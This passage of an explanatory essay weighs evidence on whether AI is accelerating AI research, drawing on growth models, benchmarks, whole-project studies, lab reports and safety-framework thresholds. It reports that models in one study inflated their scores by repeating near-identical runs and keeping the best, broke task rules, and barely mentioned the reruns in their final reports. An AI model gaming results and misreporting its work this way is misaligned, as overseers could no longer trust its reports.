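Progress can still jump when AI takes over the research, even if β is greater than λ. If AI multiplied a company's research effort by ten, progress would be about four times as fast with λ at 0.6. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down from that higher level depends on the difference between λ and β.

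The research organisation Forethought has applied this kind of model to AI software. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the loop, holding computing power for experiments fixed while research labour grows in proportion to software quality. The results depend on the returns to research, the size of the initial jump and how far software can improve.

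*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* notes that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024, so the two papers are not independent evidence about returns. The simulation also starts once AI has automated AI research, so it cannot show whether a particular model has reached that point.

In this model, a score on ARC-AGI-3 could at most support the assumption that research effort grows with AI capability, and only if AI systems that do well on the games also do well at research.

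### The work that AI does not do

As long as people do part of the research, their part limits the speed-up. Suppose AI does 26% of the work, which is Anthropic's estimate of the share that Claude led in August 2026. If AI does its part instantly and the rest takes as long as before, a 100-day project takes 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. If AI does its part twice as fast as people did, the project takes 87 days, which is 1.15 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half of the work.

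This limit holds only if nothing else changes. AI may also help people with the 74% they still lead, or make experiments require so few resources that researchers can run many instead of having to choose one.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used similar reasoning in a post to argue that a large rise in Anthropic's code output need not mean much faster research. One reply gives the example of a team that spent half its time on coding. If the rest of its work is a strict bottleneck, useful output can at most double, however fast the coding becomes. If the amount of code grows much more than that, either the rest of the work has also sped up or much of the extra code adds little.

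Waiting for experiments is another possible bottleneck. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so they too could become steadily faster. But the wait shortens only if researchers don't use the added efficiency to run larger experiments.

### Tests of research engineering

Some benchmarks consist of work that AI researchers do, so they give much more direct evidence about self-improvement than puzzles do. An early example is RE-Bench (2024), which compares agents with human experts on seven problems in machine-learning engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. METR, which built the test, found that agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast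 as people, but benefited less from extra time.

METR later included RE-Bench in a larger collection of tasks that it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. By mid-2026 the collection was too easy to give a clear answer. METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated some runs. According to R&D World, one version gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

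OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21% at launch. OpenAI now also has internal tests based on its own research, including debugging, running experiments and improving another model, according to an OpenAI statement in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

Scores have also risen quickly on other engineering tests. *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of such results, reports that the success rate on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, rose from 16.9% at launch to 64.4% in February 2026. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, the best agents of early 2026 scored 25–28%, about half the 51% scored by models that people had tuned. Of these tests, PostTrainBench is the closest to self-improvement, and agents were furthest behind on it.

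Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the best case for inferring faster AI development from a solved benchmark. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the programming test SWE-bench, close to the limit set by errors in the test. He considers the test a good proxy for coding skill and says that most people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. He concludes that AI has automated a major part of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it.

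Clark's argument doesn't have to show general intelligence first, because the test resembles the work. It can also be checked against a prediction by most of the researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* that solving the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research. But Clark's evidence is about how widely people use AI for coding, while the size of the speed-up depends on how much of their time coding used to take.

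Agents also do well when they have a single number to improve. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* reports that 77 records cut the time from 45 to 1.4 minutes, and that contributors credited AI systems with helping on four recent ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models a version of this task without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but no model produced a fundamentally new method.

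### Tests of whole research projects

Engineering is only part of research. Two studies from 2026 gave agents a question and let them decide what to try, how to test it and when to give up.

| | Epoch AI | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a better training method | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
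| Resources | 3,000 GPU-hours each | Six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits |
| Standard | Gain from a recent human method | Review by the paper's own authors |
| Result | 15% and 2% of that gain | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6 |

Epoch AI's comparison method was SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO was too recent to be in the training data of Sol or Fable 5. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made by breaking the task's rules. The 2% figure for Fable 5 comes from the full report (Owen, 2026); Owen and Bye describe its method only as a failure.

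Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. This raises the score even when the method is useless, because if identical runs vary at random with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten will on average be about three points above the mean. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing.

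The standard was demanding, because SDPO is a published success and many ideas that human researchers try fail. A good researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The follow-up tests are therefore more informative. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate experiment. None of the three matched the paper's result, so they had trouble carrying out even an idea that people had already shown to work. Astra, the first model to solve ARC-AGI-3, scored highest, but Owen and Bye think it did so mostly from memory.

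In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

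The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

Most of the problems were errors of judgement. The agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and wrote up the negative results as findings. One reviewer called it a huge leap to go from a few failed signals to "there are no signals". The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

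Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. NeurIPS also rejects most papers that people submit. But the two papers scored far below the acceptance level, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software failed in nearly all the same ways. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a similar result on a broader test. Five models had 12 hours each for 25 research challenges in which they had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five fell short of the target.

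Neither study establishes how much such weaknesses slow AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from open-ended research and how much from steadily raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents that cannot write a NeurIPS paper could still greatly speed it up.

### Judging research ideas

An agent that could recognise a weak project might learn to avoid one. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The two papers were both bad, however, so we can't tell whether that reviewer had good judgement or simply rejected everything.

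Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026), two newer models scored near chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance.

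Small differences in score on this test mean little, because a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Even the best result in August was barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun therefore doesn't show that models' judgement got worse, but it also gives no sign that they were catching up with people.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone tries them, so the models in *TASTE* could in principle have been right where they disagreed with the experts. *IdeaTaste* (2026) makes that less likely. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing published in 2026. When experts reviewed them without knowing which were which, the AI proposals did worst on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared fared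 worst of all, so they were probably not overlooked opportunities. The models often found the same broad directions as people but had trouble turning them into a concrete approach.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The finding was part of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also reported continued exponential gains on some tasks, particularly coding.

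Models do better at choosing the next step inside a project. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Developers can train this skill because the record of a finished project shows which choices worked. *The Tasteful Agent* trained a model on such records, and the model's advice raised another agent's success rate on unseen tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Whole proposals are harder to learn from, since a research programme may take months or years to succeed or fail.

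### What the laboratories report

Tests leave out much of what happens inside an AI company, so the companies' own records are a better guide to the speed of research, though they are harder for outsiders to check. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues found that experts disagreed about what the heavy use of AI in research means. Some saw it as a sign that full automation was coming, and others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

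Anthropic's 26%, up from below 1% in February, comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure, and "led" means that Claude took the lead under human supervision. Other ways of counting give very different results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports an Anthropic statement that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

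None of these shares measures speed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then examined Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

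By the strict calculation, a share of 26% is too small to produce a speed-up of 1.7, which would require AI to do at least 41% of the work instantly. Three explanations are plausible: Claude's share had risen further by October, AI was also speeding up the work that people led, or the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

METR's estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so benchmark scores are part of this evidence. The relevant measure is how fast results rise across many benchmarks, which no single score shows. The index has no natural units, however, so progress that is "twice as fast" on one scale could be "one and a half times" as fast on another reasonable scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

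Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In August, however, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records of discovery for seven long-running optimisation problems, including NanoGPT, chess software and matrix multiplication, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Decades of work on matrix multiplication had lowered the exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size to only about 2.37. In October, an AI-generated method from OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. The August finding is therefore already partly out of date, though one large jump does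 not establish a trend.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the lab, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

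Seven weeks after Argon's release, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that he did not claim this process runs by itself.

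The two statements may both be true. In the growth model, AI can become a major factor by doing more and more of the research while progress stays at a steady rate, if its extra effort only makes up for improvements becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about Google's release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google would have to publish an updated capability index to show that something had changed since October.

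### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies have committed to extra precautions if their models become able to speed up AI research too much. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for self-improvement.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Put strong security in place |
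| Critical | Fully automate AI research, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

In Anthropic's policy from the same year, one threshold was a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A higher threshold was dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

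To apply such a threshold, a company chooses tasks that any model above it should be able to complete. A model that fails them is probably below the threshold, and the company can proceed with its existing safeguards. A model that passes could be on either side, because the tasks are easier than the work the threshold describes. The tests therefore stop being useful for this decision once models pass them, which is when the decision becomes harder.

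An Anthropic system card described all the company's tests of AI research as close to saturation. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record of estimating how much AI helps them. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

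In July 2026, OpenAI decided that no GPT-5.6 model reached the High level (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). That month it also advertised that Sol had helped train the smaller model Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this. Saving weeks on one model may not be the same as giving every researcher a capable assistant, but it is relevant to the threshold, so OpenAI should have explained in the system card why it was not enough.

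METR agreed that Sol was below the Critical level. It also said that none of its time-horizon figures for Sol was a robust measurement, so its conclusion about the level must have depended largely on other evidence.

The speed condition in OpenAI's Critical level will not become obsolete when models solve a benchmark. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about double the earlier pace, well below the condition's fivefold speed. But a company could confirm that it had met the condition only after several months at that speed, when the models the condition was meant to guard against would already exist. To get an earlier warning, the company would have to track something it can measure every month, such as whether the same gain in capability takes fewer researchers and less computing power than before.
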